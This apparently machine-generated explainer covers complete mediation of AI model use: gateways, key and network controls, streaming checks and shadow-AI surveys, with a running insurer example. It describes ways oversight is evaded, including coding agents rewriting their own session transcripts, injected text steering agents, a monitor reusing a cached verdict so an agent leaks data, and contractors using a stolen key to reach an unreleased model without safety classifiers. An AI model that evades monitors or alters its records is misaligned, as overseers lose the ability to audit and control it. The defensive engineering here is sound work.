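# Complete mediation of AI model use: how deployers try to ensure that every call and action is monitored

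## What does it mean for every model call to pass a monitor?

Complete mediation is a computer security principle that requires every access to a protected resource to pass an authorisation check, including accesses by trusted programs and accesses at unusual times such as start-up and repair. Engineers developed it in the 1970s for operating systems, to protect resources such as files and memory. Organisations that deploy AI models now similarly want every request to a model, and every action a model takes, to reach a component that can log, review or stop it. How close they can get depends a lot on how requests and actions are routed through their systems.

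### One call, and where to check it

A model call is one request to an AI model, together with its response. For example, a claims handler at an imaginary insurer opens the company's assistant in a browser, pastes in a letter from a claimant and asks for a summary. The insurer's server adds some standing instructions, attaches the secret key that identifies the company as a customer, and sends everything over an encrypted connection to the provider, the firm that runs the model. The model writes a summary, and the server passes it back to the handler.

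The letter could have been checked at several points. Software on the handler's laptop could have read it before it left the browser. The insurer's server had the full text and the user's identity. The insurer might also route model calls from that server through a gateway, a machine where it can check and log them all in one place. The office network is a weaker place to check because, unless the insurer decrypts its own traffic, the network equipment shows only that a connection went to the provider and how much data it carried. The provider receives the full letter, but it applies its own rules and keeps its own records, which the insurer may have no right to read. An oversight layer is any component around a model that logs, reviews or blocks its calls or actions.

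A useful record of the call would include the time, the person, the application, the model and its version, the prompt, the response and the result of any check. Logs often leave some of this out. If the gateway identifies the caller only by the application's key, an investigator can find out that the claims assistant sent the letter, but not which of four hundred handlers pasted it in.

Suppose the handler is in a hurry and pastes the letter into a chatbot on a personal account instead. The model may well be the same, but the call doesn't go through the insurer's server or gateway, so the insurer has no record of it. This is shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval or knowledge.

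If the handler asks the assistant to settle the claim and not just summarise it, the insurer needs an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools that let it act on files, networks or other software. The model still only produces text, but some of that text is a tool call, a structured request for an action. A program called the harness carries out the action and returns the result. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also uses "harness" for the runtime around the model that executes its tool calls. One sentence from the handler can now set off dozens of model calls and dozens of actions, and the calls and actions need separate checks. A gateway in front of the model can log its proposal to pay the claimant, but the insurer must check its own systems to confirm that the payment went out and to see what else a script did while making it.

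*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes what a thorough check on one tool call would involve. The system first checks the request's format, then applies policy, looks for risks such as sensitive data being sent out, and checks the budget. It then runs the tool in a sandbox with as few privileges as possible, checks the output, and writes an entry with reason codes to an append-only log.

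### The requirements of 1972

The idea of a monitor that no program can bypass comes from the military. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The usual defence, a barrier around the machine and its users, did not protect against someone who had a legitimate account and could write programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel commissioned by the Air Force, proposed controlling every reference a program makes to data, a device or another program. The permissions can be set out in a table with a row for every user or program and a column for every resource. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that resource: read, write, execute, or nothing. For the insurer, the cell where "claims assistant" meets "claims database" might contain "read".

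A reference monitor is the mechanism that consults the table. Anderson required that it be tamper-proof, that the system invoke it every time, and that it be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Tamper-proofing is the easiest to justify. If the claims agent can edit the file that lists its permissions, those permissions limit the agent only until it changes them.

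Anderson concluded that if a system makes an exception to constant invocation by suspending the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A deployer who grants an exemption must therefore show that the exempt programs meet these requirements. Engineers now use the term "trusted computing base" for the set of components that must work correctly for the monitor's guarantee to hold. If our insurer lets a nightly batch job skip the gateway because the volume is inconvenient, the batch job joins the trusted computing base, even if nobody documents it.

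A monitor has to be small enough for somebody to examine all of it, because failed attacks can't show that it works in all cases. The Air Force already used "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into a system and reported the holes they found. Anderson doubted their value as evidence, because a team that failed to break in would show only that the system's security was unknown. At the time, no known team had failed.

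Anderson then applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to go through the operating system's supervisor for input and output, and the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always in force. If the supervisor itself is counted as the monitor, then the monitor had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. A number of penetration exercises had also already succeeded, so the system did not resist tampering. The same problem can arise with almost any oversight layer for AI. Someone may find a path around the check and be told that the software on that path is trustworthy, when that software is too large to analyse completely.

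The concept also depends on Anderson's assumptions that the system has positively identified every user, that locks and guards protect the hardware, that the communication lines are safe and that the hardware works. If the system misidentifies a user, even a perfect monitor will apply the wrong user's permissions.

### Every access, every time

Three years later Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, included complete mediation in a list of eight design principles for protecting information in computers. They stated it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the rule applies during initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as in normal running, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. A key shared by four hundred claims handlers doesn't meet that requirement,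 because it doesn't show which of them made a request.

Checking every request is slow, so designers are tempted to remember that one request passed and allow the next without checking it. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted people to treat such proposals sceptically, because authority can change between requests, and every remembered result then has to be updated.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for agents that work through a command line, and gives an example of this. An agent uploads a harmless status report to an outside website, which the policy allows. It then copies the company's confidential inventory into the same file and issues exactly the same upload command. The monitor should allow the first upload and block the second, because the file's content has changed even though the command has not. A monitor that reused its first answer would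 let the agent leak the inventory. Li and colleagues note a related weakness in everyday agent software, where a permission that a user grants once continues to apply to later actions.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look. That approach seems about right for AI deployments too, where nobody has yet shown complete mediation of a whole company.

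The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still uses Anderson's wording in its catalogue of security measures, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020). Control AC-25 calls for a reference monitor with the same three properties and repeats the phrase "small enough to be subject to analysis". The August 2025 update revised other controls but did not change this one. NIST's commentary explains that the three properties are meant to guard, respectively, against adversaries who compromise the mechanism, adversaries who bypass it, and hidden flaws that incomplete testing would miss.

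The catalogue does not make this control compulsory, though. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reference page on the control, shows it in none of the low, moderate or high baselines, the default sets of controls for systems of increasing sensitivity. Even an organisation that follows the high baseline gets a reference monitor only if it chooses to add one. Guidance for AI is at an early stage. NIST plans versions of the controls for single agents and for groups of agents in its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, but the one outline it has released so far concerns predictive AI. The project got its present name in October 2026, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal usage.

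### Before or after, open or closed

Some monitors, called inline monitors, decide whether to allow an action before it takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes this as a cycle of intercepting, evaluating and committing. The monitor suspends the tool call and works out what state the call would produce. If the policy accepts that state, the tool runs. If not, the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so the agent can try something else. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies the same idea to the individual requests a running program makes to the operating system, so a denied operation never runs.

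An offline monitor reviews records afterwards. It can run slowly and look at a whole day's work at once, but by then the insurer's money has left the account. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this option under the name of compromise recording. They compared it to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, where a thief can easily get the papers but will leave damage that the owner notices. Computer systems rarely relied on it, they explained, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. Some AI agents can also alter the record of what they did. Li and colleagues found that two of the three coding agents they tested could rewrite the transcript of their own session when running in the most permissive mode. Offline monitoring is therefore of little use unless the log is stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

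*Kairos* (2026) describes an option between the two, in which a monitor can hold an effect in a staging area and release it later. The paper argues that a monitor that must answer at once will either refuse legitimate work or let attacks through.

When a monitor breaks, a fail-open system lets calls through and a fail-closed system stops them. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes a fail-closed gateway that uses a language model to judge tool calls and denies every call if that model is down. Li and colleagues tested the model-based permission monitors of two commercial coding agents by feeding each monitor five kinds of failed reply, such as an empty answer or a dropped connection. In all ten combinations the action was blocked, but only after one to three minutes of retries.

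Complete mediation implies failing closed, so when the insurer's gateway goes down, the claims desk stops working too, and somebody will propose letting traffic through unmonitored until the gateway is repaired. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument for refusing access by default applies here. Users complain within minutes when a mechanism wrongly refuses them, but wrongly granted access may go unnoticed indefinitely because nobody complains about it.

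### Calls that never arrive and calls that fool the monitor

A harmful call can escape detection by bypassing the monitor, or by reaching a monitor that misjudges it as harmless. Bypasses lower coverage, which is the share of calls or actions that reach a monitor. Misjudgements lower recall, which is the share of harmful calls that the monitor flags among those that reach it.

Suppose the insurer's staff and software make a thousand model calls in a day, and nine hundred go through the gateway, so coverage is 90 per cent. Ten of the calls leak medical details, but only four of those ten go through the gateway. The monitor flags three of the four, so its recall is 75 per cent. Although both figures are fairly high, the company catches only three of the ten leaks, because the monitor misses one and the other six bypass the gateway.

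A better monitor would help only with the one. The one also left a record, so an offline review might still find it later. The six left no record at the gateway, so a dashboard built on gateway logs would not show them. Saltzer and Schroeder made a similar point about unwanted access paths in general. Normal use does not exercise these paths and so does not reveal them, which means someone has to look for them.

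The history of Son's gateway shows what that looking involves. An earlier version of the paper described 123 paths from agent to system as "100% mediated". The July 2026 revision replaces that claim with a count of 59 paths. Of these, 43 pass through a check, ten are read-only or touch nothing that needs protection, and six reach protected resources without a check. The new count is less impressive but much more informative, because a percentage means little unless readers know how its author listed the paths.

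Monitors can also block harmless actions. In tests by Li and colleagues, one of the two permission monitors blocked a harmless action on a test file because it classified the action as irreversible destruction. Neither coverage nor recall measures these false alarms, but staff who encounter enough of them will look for another tool.

### When the subject is a model

When a program in the 1972 system asked to write to a file, the monitor only had to look up the cell that recorded whether the write was allowed. Model calls don't arrive in that form. "Summarise this letter and let the usual people know" names no resource or operation, and whether it is harmful depends on what the letter contains and who the usual people are. A second model is a natural choice for reading such requests.

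That makes Anderson's requirements hard to meet. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, contains two classifiers built on language models, and acknowledges in its limitations section that both are part of the trusted computing base, because their verdicts decide what the agent may see and do. A neural network is not small enough to analyse in the sense Anderson meant in 1972. Li and colleagues add that a model used as a monitor reads text written by the agent under review, so the agent has some influence over the monitor's verdict. They also argue that rules placed in the agent's own instructions, such as "stay in this folder", meet none of the three requirements, because the model may ignore them, text from a hostile web page can override them, and nobody can verify their effect in advance. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) shows a theoretical limit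 as well, which is that an exact monitor exists only where a program can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden.

Anderson's old report is most relevant today to models that write programs. Anderson thought that the machines of 1972 could safely run a shared query system, where users could only put questions to a database, but could not contain users who wrote their own programs. An assistant that only answers questions about claims is roughly like the query system, while a coding agent with a command line is like the programmer. Sistla and colleagues point out that a single command from such an agent may start a script whose effects on files and networks are hard to predict from its text, and that running the script to find out may do the damage one wanted to prevent.

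It is debatable whether the model resembles the malicious user whom the Air Force feared. According to Li and colleagues, agent software treats the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system assumes that any program might be hostile. Sistla and colleagues treat the model as untrusted, as an operating system would, because injected text can steer a model that has no bad intentions of its own. The answer makes little difference to the design of the check, because a well-meaning agent that has read a poisoned web page can send the same tool call as a treacherous agent.

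The last change is probably the hardest for a company to deal with. The files in Anderson's report sat inside one computer, and the monitor stood between them and everyone else. A model has no such single location. The insurer's staff can reach the same model through the claims assistant, a key that a developer obtained last year, a feature in another vendor's product or a personal account. If the company that made the model has published its weights, a copy can also run on a laptop. Agents add more routes because, as *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* observes, they may discover new tools while running. The paper therefore asks for a privileged step that classifies each new tool before anything uses it.

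*AgentKernel* states that its security guarantees hold only if its three adapters are the only paths by which agents reach models, tools and storage. An operating system can largely meet such a condition because its hardware can force every memory reference through the same circuits. The insurer has no such hardware beneath a model it rents from another firm, but it does control its keys, network, staff laptops and claims database.

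## How can a checkpoint be made the only route to a model?

The insurer has to know every route to a model before it can make its gateway the only one. Six routes are common, including the gateway, and they differ in who sees the text of a call and who can stop it.

| Route | Who can log the text | Who can block the call |
|---|---|---|
| Company gateway | The company and the provider | The company, one call at a time |
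| Direct call to the provider's API with a key | The provider; the company only if the calling program keeps a log | The provider; the company, by revoking the key or closing the network path |
| Cloud platform that resells the model | The cloud firm; the company, through its cloud account | The company, through the access rules of its cloud account |
| Consumer account | The provider; the company only on devices or networks it controls | The provider; the company, on those same devices and networks |
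| AI feature inside other software | The software vendor and its model provider | The vendor; the company, if the vendor offers a setting |
| Open-weight model on one's own hardware | Whoever runs the machine | Whoever runs the machine |

An API is the interface through which a program uses the model. A gateway checks each request, then makes the same API call that a developer's script would make. Without further measures, the provider will answer any call made with a valid key, from any machine, whether or not it went through the gateway.

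The provider does see those calls and may look for misuse in them. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary on the company's own risk assessment, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. One reason is that an attack may consist of many requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that the company introduced for business customers in September 2026, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. But the provider is looking for breaches of its own rules, and a handler who sends a medical letter through the wrong account probably breaks none of them.

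A cloud platform gives the insurer more control. For Claude on Amazon's cloud, AWS offers a way to sign requests that works with the customer's existing access policies, roles and auditing. The insurer's cloud administrators can therefore decide who may call the model much as they decide who may open a storage folder. But a developer whose cloud role is too broad may be able to reach the model without asking anyone for a provider key.

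When an AI feature is built into other software, the call to the model usually leaves from the vendor's servers, so the insurer's gateway cannot check it. The insurer can sometimes restrict which accounts its staff use. Trend Micro, a security company, documents a setting that allows access to Microsoft Copilot only from corporate accounts. The insurer depends on whatever logs the vendor is willing to share for a record of what staff typed.

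### Closing the direct API route

A company can close the direct API route more completely than any other, because it largely controls the keys and network connections that the route depends on. This work has four parts, and omitting any of them leaves a way around the gateway.

**Keys.** A static provider key works for anyone who has a copy. The insurer therefore creates a new key for the gateway, stores it where only the gateway can read it, and revokes every other key. People tend to put off revoking old keys because they aren't sure which jobs still use them. Anthropic's *Authentication* still lists static keys as suitable for local development, prototypes, scripts and servers whose owners control secret storage, so those are sensible places to start looking for old keys.

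**Credentials for callers.** The claims assistant no longer has a provider key, so it has to prove its identity to the gateway. The insurer's identity provider, the service that already handles log-ins for its staff and programs, can issue the assistant a short-lived signed token. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, describes this kind of arrangement for coding tools, where the tool starts a small program that signs in and fetches a token whenever it needs one. When a developer leaves the company, they lose access once the insurer closes their account, so nobody has to change a shared key.

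The token also helps the insurer identify from the log who sent the letter, provided that the assistant passes on the handler's identity as well as its own. Otherwise the insurer has replaced a shared key with a shared token and still can't identify the sender.

The gateway can give up its static key too. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a program presents a signed token from the customer's identity provider, which Anthropic checks against rules the customer has set. If the token passes, Anthropic returns a short-lived access token tied to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. Anthropic says in *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* that each program can have its own identity, roles and audit trail instead of a shared key. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes the same kind of exchange for its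 API and its coding agent Codex. In OpenAI's example for programs on Amazon's cloud, the identity token lasts 300 seconds and works only with OpenAI. A thief who copied that token would have at most five minutes to exchange it, but the resulting access token has its own lifetime.

The insurer could easily adopt this feature in a way that makes its problem worse. If it writes a rule that accepts any of its programs, each program can obtain its own access token and call the provider directly. That would leave no keys to steal, but it would also let every program bypass the checkpoint. The rule has to accept only the gateway's identity, while all other programs use their tokens only to reach the gateway.

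**Outbound traffic.** The insurer's firewall should refuse connections to the providers' API addresses from every machine except the gateway. This blocks calls made with keys the insurer doesn't know about, including a developer's personal key. A list of blocked addresses will always be somewhat out of date, because new providers appear and cloud platforms serve the same models from their own addresses. On servers, the insurer can block calls more reliably by instead refusing all outbound connections except those on a short approved list. That rule would be hard to apply to office laptops, which need much of the web.

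**Provider settings.** Providers offer two restrictions that are easy to confuse. An IP allowlist stops outsiders on other networks from using the insurer's account, while a tenant restriction stops people on the insurer's network from using other accounts.

With an allowlist, the customer names the network addresses from which it will make calls. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains that OpenAI then rejects API requests from any other address, even if they carry a valid key. A key that a developer had pasted into a personal project would stop working on their home network. *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes Anthropic's equivalent for Enterprise plans, which checks the source address of every authenticated request. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate setting for ChatGPT workspaces, the accounts that organisations share among their staff.

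A project within an OpenAI account can have its own API allowlist, which replaces the organisation's list rather than adding to it. A forgotten test project with a broad list therefore stays open after the insurer has tightened the main one. The allowlist covers only API requests, not sign-ins to the management site. OpenAI checks the address it receives, after any translation by equipment in the insurer's network, and many offices send all their traffic through one shared public address. If the gateway shares that address with four hundred laptops, allowing the gateway also allows the laptops, so the gateway needs its own outgoing address.

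A tenant restriction works through the insurer's proxy, the server that passes web traffic from the office to the internet. The proxy decrypts each request to Claude and adds a line listing the organisations whose accounts the request may use. Anthropic blocks the request if it uses any other account. According to Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions*, this covers the website, the desktop app, API keys and OAuth tokens (which apps receive when a user signs in). Anthropic tells customers to make the proxy overwrite any such line already in the request, since otherwise the software making the request could supply its own list.

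OpenAI's version covers less. In *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise*, OpenAI tells customers to apply the added line to requests for the ChatGPT website, to limit which workspaces a person can open. OpenAI leaves API calls made with a personal key to the firewall. People can also use ChatGPT without signing in, and the customer has to block that separately. The ChatGPT desktop and mobile apps accept only certain security certificates, which is meant to prevent interception, so the proxy can read their traffic only if the customer installs its own certificates through device-management software. The customer can block the apps' addresses instead, but then nobody on that network can use the apps, even with an Enterprise account.

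Once this is in place, the insurer should test it with calls that ought to fail, because a successful call through the gateway shows only that the gateway works. A call with the gateway's key from another address should return an error, and so should a call with a personal key from an office laptop. OpenAI says that changes to its list can take up to 15 minutes to apply, so a test run sooner may give a misleading result.

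### When part of the route breaks

This design fails closed by default. If the gateway goes down, the claims assistant stops, because no other machine has a key or an open connection. To fail open, the insurer would need a spare key outside the gateway and a hole in the firewall for it. That would leave a direct API route open all year for the sake of a few hours' use. The spare key would also be an obvious target for theft, and a person who used it on an ordinary day might leave no record at the gateway.

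The money is probably better spent on a second gateway that applies the same checks. The insurer has to set it up in advance, with its own identity and an address on the provider's list. OpenAI advises customers to confirm the outgoing addresses of their disaster-recovery systems before they switch on an organisation-wide list, because a backup whose address isn't listed will fail when it is needed.

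The deployer has more of a choice when the gateway still runs but the component that judges content has stopped. The gateway can refuse all calls, or it can fail open, letting them through and logging them for later review. Suppose the judging component is down for one hour and the insurer makes a hundred calls. If the gateway fails open, all hundred calls are logged but none are checked inline, and an offline monitor can read them that evening. Failing open may be acceptable for an assistant that only summarises letters for staff, but it is much harder to defend for an agent that can pay claims.

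Some parts of the system fail open by default. A tenant restriction depends on the line that the proxy adds. Anthropic says in *Tenant restrictions*, its guide for the government version of Claude, that the restriction applies "only for traffic that passes through that proxy". If a fault makes the insurer's proxy pass traffic along without decrypting it, it can't add the line, and personal accounts start to work again. Nobody will complain, so the fault could last for months unless the insurer has an automatic test, such as a regular attempt to sign in with an account that the restriction should refuse. A badly formed line blocks even permitted accounts, because both Anthropic and OpenAI reject requests that carry one.

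An outage at the identity provider can also stop every caller. If tokens are short-lived, the claims assistant has to fetch new ones regularly, and it stops working if its current token expires during an outage. Longer lifetimes would keep it running, but they would also give a thief more time to use a stolen token. No lifetime suits every caller, and an insurer might reasonably give a nightly batch job a different one from a coding tool on a laptop.

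### Checking an answer while it is still arriving

A gateway can check a prompt before it sends anything to the provider. Checking the response is harder because most chat tools stream it, showing each piece of text as the model produces it. People like streaming because they can start reading at once, but they may have read half an answer before the monitor has seen the rest.

Suppose a model produces 40 words a second, so a 600-word answer takes 15 seconds. If the gateway holds the answer back until it is complete, the monitor can check the whole text before anyone reads it, but the handler sees nothing for 15 seconds plus the time the check takes. If the gateway checks and releases the answer 80 words at a time, the first words appear after two seconds plus the time for one short check.

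Checking an answer in blocks shortens the delay, but a monitor that looks at each block of 80 words by itself might miss a problem that spans several blocks. For example, an answer might describe a patient's illness in the second sentence and give the patient's name near the end, and neither block might look wrong alone. To catch this, the gateway can have the monitor reread the whole answer so far each time a new block arrives. It would then stop the answer before the name appears. A 600-word answer needs eight checks, which cover 80 words, then 160, and so on up to 600. The monitor reads 2,840 words in total, nearly five times as many as in a single check at the end.

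Even the rereading monitor can't retract text that is already on the handler's screen, so it acts too late if the early part of an answer is harmful but only a later sentence makes that clear. The insurer has to decide whether that matters. It matters little if the reader is a staff member who is allowed to see the claim file anyway, so blocks of 80 words seem fine. For members of the public using the insurer's website, it is safer to hold back the whole answer until the monitor has checked it.

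Agents make this easier in one respect. A harness normally needs a complete tool call before it can act, so the gateway can stream the agent's commentary and hold back the tool call until the monitor approves it. The delay is small because tool calls are often short.

The gateway should log what the model produced and how much of that it passed on. A handler may close the browser halfway through a response, or the monitor may cut the response off. If the log contains only the full response, someone reading it later could think the handler saw text that never arrived.

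### Keys in the wrong hands

All of this assumes that the insurer knows where its keys are. Companies lose track of keys partly because developers hand them to other services. In October 2026 a breach hit OpenCode Console, a service connected with the coding agent OpenCode. Poireault (2026), in *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, reports that it may have exposed users' API keys for those three providers. A company whose developer had stored a key there would have needed to revoke it quickly, which it could do only if it knew the key existed. Searching public code for leaked keys would not have found it, because it was stored in someone else's private system. An IP allowlist would have made the key of little use to an outsider until the company revoked it.

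Someone with a stolen key can attack the customer as well as run up its bill. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers, and caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Such calls bypass the customer's gateway, so the customer has to rely on the provider to notice them.

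Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes how a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, firms whose staff write and rate text for training models, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key. They then used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable and was not on general release. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) recounts the incident, though the article is mainly about a different failure on the same platforms.

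The path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was accessible through it for roughly two of them. The model ran without the classifiers that normally block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the access in April 2026 from someone outside the company. It contained the access within 90 minutes of finding out and closed the path the same day. Nobody took the model's weights, reached customer data or broke into the company's core networks.

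Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (21 April 2026) may concern the same events, since the month and model match. Bloomberg's source said a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day Anthropic announced a limited release, and had used the model regularly since.

Ninety minutes from the tip is a fast response, but the contractors had already been using the key for some time. Anthropic evidently had records of what they did, and thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says that the company reviewed the logs to confirm its view that the risk was low. thezvi agrees that use for biological weapons is unlikely, and worries more that somebody collected the model's answers to train another model on them. Either way, logging alone did not check whether this key should have been able to reach this model, or raise an alarm when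 it did.

The case suggests that the insurer should limit each key to the models its holder needs. A key limited in this way would not have given the contractors access to Mythos Preview. A short-lived credential might have helped less, because people who could exploit the flaw once could perhaps have done so again when the credential expired. According to ai.rud.is, the contractors' access ran through the vendor environment and not through the production API that Anthropic's customers use, so controls on the production API alone would not have applied to it. If the insurer sends claims work to an outside firm, that firm's programs could similarly bypass the insurer's gateway, so the insurer should make them use it too.

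### What stays out of reach

The four measures apply only to the insurer's own keys and connections. A handler can bypass them by photographing a letter with a private phone and sending it to a chatbot over the mobile network. The proxy adds nothing to that request because the request never passes through it, and the provider has no reason to connect the handler's personal account with the insurer.

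Models on private hardware are even harder to control. Once someone has downloaded an open model's weights, they can run it without a key or a network connection. No provider receives the calls, so the insurer can't use a provider's settings or get a log from one afterwards. The insurer can forbid unapproved software on a company laptop and look for the model's files, which tend to be very large, but it can do neither on a handler's own computer at home.

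The insurer may also run open-weight models on its own servers, and it can put those behind the gateway too. It sets each server to accept connections only from the gateway, just as it would for a database. If it forgets, anyone who can reach the server over the network can use the model, including strangers if the server is exposed to the internet. The gateway would log none of this use, so the insurer has to look for such servers by scanning its own network addresses, including those it rents in the cloud.

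The claims database is the best remaining checkpoint for the laptop at home. Somebody has to read a letter there before it can reach a private model, and the insurer can check and log every reading. The insurer can notice when a handler who normally opens 30 files a day copies out 3,000, but it can't tell whether a handler opened a single letter for good reason and later put it into a model, because a person can always retype what is on the screen.

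## How much workplace AI use goes unseen, and what reduces it?

The insurer can't close every route to a model, so how much of its staff's AI use it monitors depends partly on which routes they choose. Surveys of shadow AI are meant to measure those choices, but they mix up use without approval, use that breaks a rule and use that workers hide. A worker can do any one of these without the others.

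### Unapproved, forbidden or hidden

Three hypothetical claims handlers work at different insurers. Ana's employer has no rule about AI, and her manager knows she uses a free chatbot to tidy up her emails. Ben's employer bans outside chatbots, but he secretly pastes a claimant's letter into one. Chloe has her company's own assistant write a summary but lets her manager believe she wrote it herself. Ana's and Ben's calls lower their employers' coverage. Chloe's call went through the gateway and was logged in full, yet a survey about hidden AI use would count her and leave out Ana.

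Press reports conflate these cases. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *New study claims most of us are now using unauthorized AI tools* that two-thirds of workers use unapproved tools. Three days later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly* that two-thirds of office workers admit to secretly using banned tools. Ben fits both descriptions, but Ana fits only Hale's.

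The telecoms company Verizon compiles a yearly security study from almost a hundred contributors' data. According to its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), 45 per cent of employees regularly used AI on their work devices, "authorized or not", up from 15 per cent a year earlier. The press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), wrongly describes the same 45 per cent as use of unapproved "shadow AI". Many of those employees were presumably using tools that their employer had bought.

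An employer can also approve a tool without approving everything that people put into it. In the summer of 2025, Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), uploaded sensitive contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT, according to Politico's *Trump’s acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026). The agency blocks ChatGPT by default, but Gottumukkala had asked for special permission. The uploads set off several automated warnings, and a letter from US senator Grassley (2026) cites reports that the Department of Homeland Security then reviewed the uploaded material. CISA said that Gottumukkala last used the tool in mid-July 2025 under an authorised temporary exception, and that the default block remains (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal*). This wasn't shadow AI in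 the strict sense, since the agency had allowed the tool and its monitoring detected the uploads.

### Asking people and watching machines

The largest academic survey is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which the University of Melbourne ran with KPMG, a consulting firm. Its workplace results come from more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper that tests a tool for finding unapproved agents on office computers, gives the survey's sample as 48,000, which includes people who weren't asked about work.

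Among the workers who use AI, 70 per cent said they used free public tools, 42 per cent used tools from their employer and 18 per cent paid for public tools themselves. They could choose several answers, so the 70 per cent includes people who also have an approved tool. Fifty-six per cent had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing that they used it. Only 44 per cent said they had broken a policy or guideline, including 13 per cent who had done so "rarely". Estimates of shadow AI from this survey could therefore range from 44 to 70 per cent, depending on the measure used.

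Commercial surveys are smaller, and their sponsors often have something to sell. In research commissioned by Okta, which sells identity software, 52 per cent of workers used unapproved tools, according to Human Resources Director's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*. MarketingProfs summarises another survey, by the security news site Cybernews, and the careers site Resume Now published a third, *Bring Your Own AI*.

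Security companies can instead count the accounts they see in use. Netskope, which sells software for inspecting and blocking web traffic, publishes a yearly *Cloud and Threat Report* about its customers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* uses data from LayerX, a browser security firm that Akamai recently bought. Verizon also sells security services, but its report draws on many other firms' data.

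| Source | Sample | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | Over 32,000 workers, 47 countries | AI users who say they have broken an AI policy | 44% |
| Cybernews, in MarketingProfs | 1,003 US workers, August 2025 | Workers who say they use unapproved tools | 59% |
| Resume Now | 1,020 US workers, May 2026 | Workers who say they have used tools they signed up for themselves | 76% |
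| Verizon | Work devices, data to November 2025 | AI users on non-corporate accounts | 67% |
| Netskope | Customers' traffic, 2025 | AI users who use personal AI apps | 47% |
| Akamai | Browsers of LayerX customers | AI conversations under a personal identity | 47% |

Some of the differences between surveys come from the wording. Resume Now's figure includes 16 per cent who use such tools only rarely. Without them it would be 60 per cent, almost the same as Cybernews's.

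The two 47 per cent figures match partly by coincidence, because Netskope counts people and Akamai counts conversations. In Akamai's data, the average user had 36 conversations and the busiest 5 per cent had at least 144 each, so a few heavy users can change Akamai's figure a lot. A work email address doesn't prove that the company manages the account. In Akamai's chart, 14.4 per cent of conversations under corporate addresses ran on personal subscriptions. Adding those to Akamai's 47 per cent brings the share of conversations outside company-managed accounts to about 55 per cent.

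Surveys can capture AI use on private phones, which company software can't detect. But they depend on people's memory and honesty, and on whether people know what their employer has approved. The Melbourne researchers think even their anonymous survey may understate bad habits, because people prefer to give answers that make them look good. Account data avoids self-reporting but doesn't record whether the employer gave permission. Ana's employer may be happy with her free account, and monitoring software would still count it as personal. The firms in this data have also bought a monitoring product, so they may control AI more tightly than most.

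The two methods give different figures even for ordinary use. In a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees in February 2026, 28 per cent said they used AI at work at least a few times a week, as Tom's Hardware (2026) reports. Akamai found that only 18 per cent of employees wrote a prompt in a given week. The samples differ, and browser software would also miss anything people typed into a phone.

Roughly half of the AI use on monitored work computers seems to go through accounts the employer doesn't manage. The share for all AI use for work is probably higher, because the data doesn't cover private devices.

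### What unseen use costs

The most quoted figures on harm come from a yearly study of data breaches by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, for IBM. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) was the first edition to cover shadow AI, and 20 per cent of the organisations in it had suffered an incident involving it. In the 2026 edition the share was 43 per cent, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed account of the report. About half of these incidents led to data loss or compromise, and about one in five to a regulatory fine.

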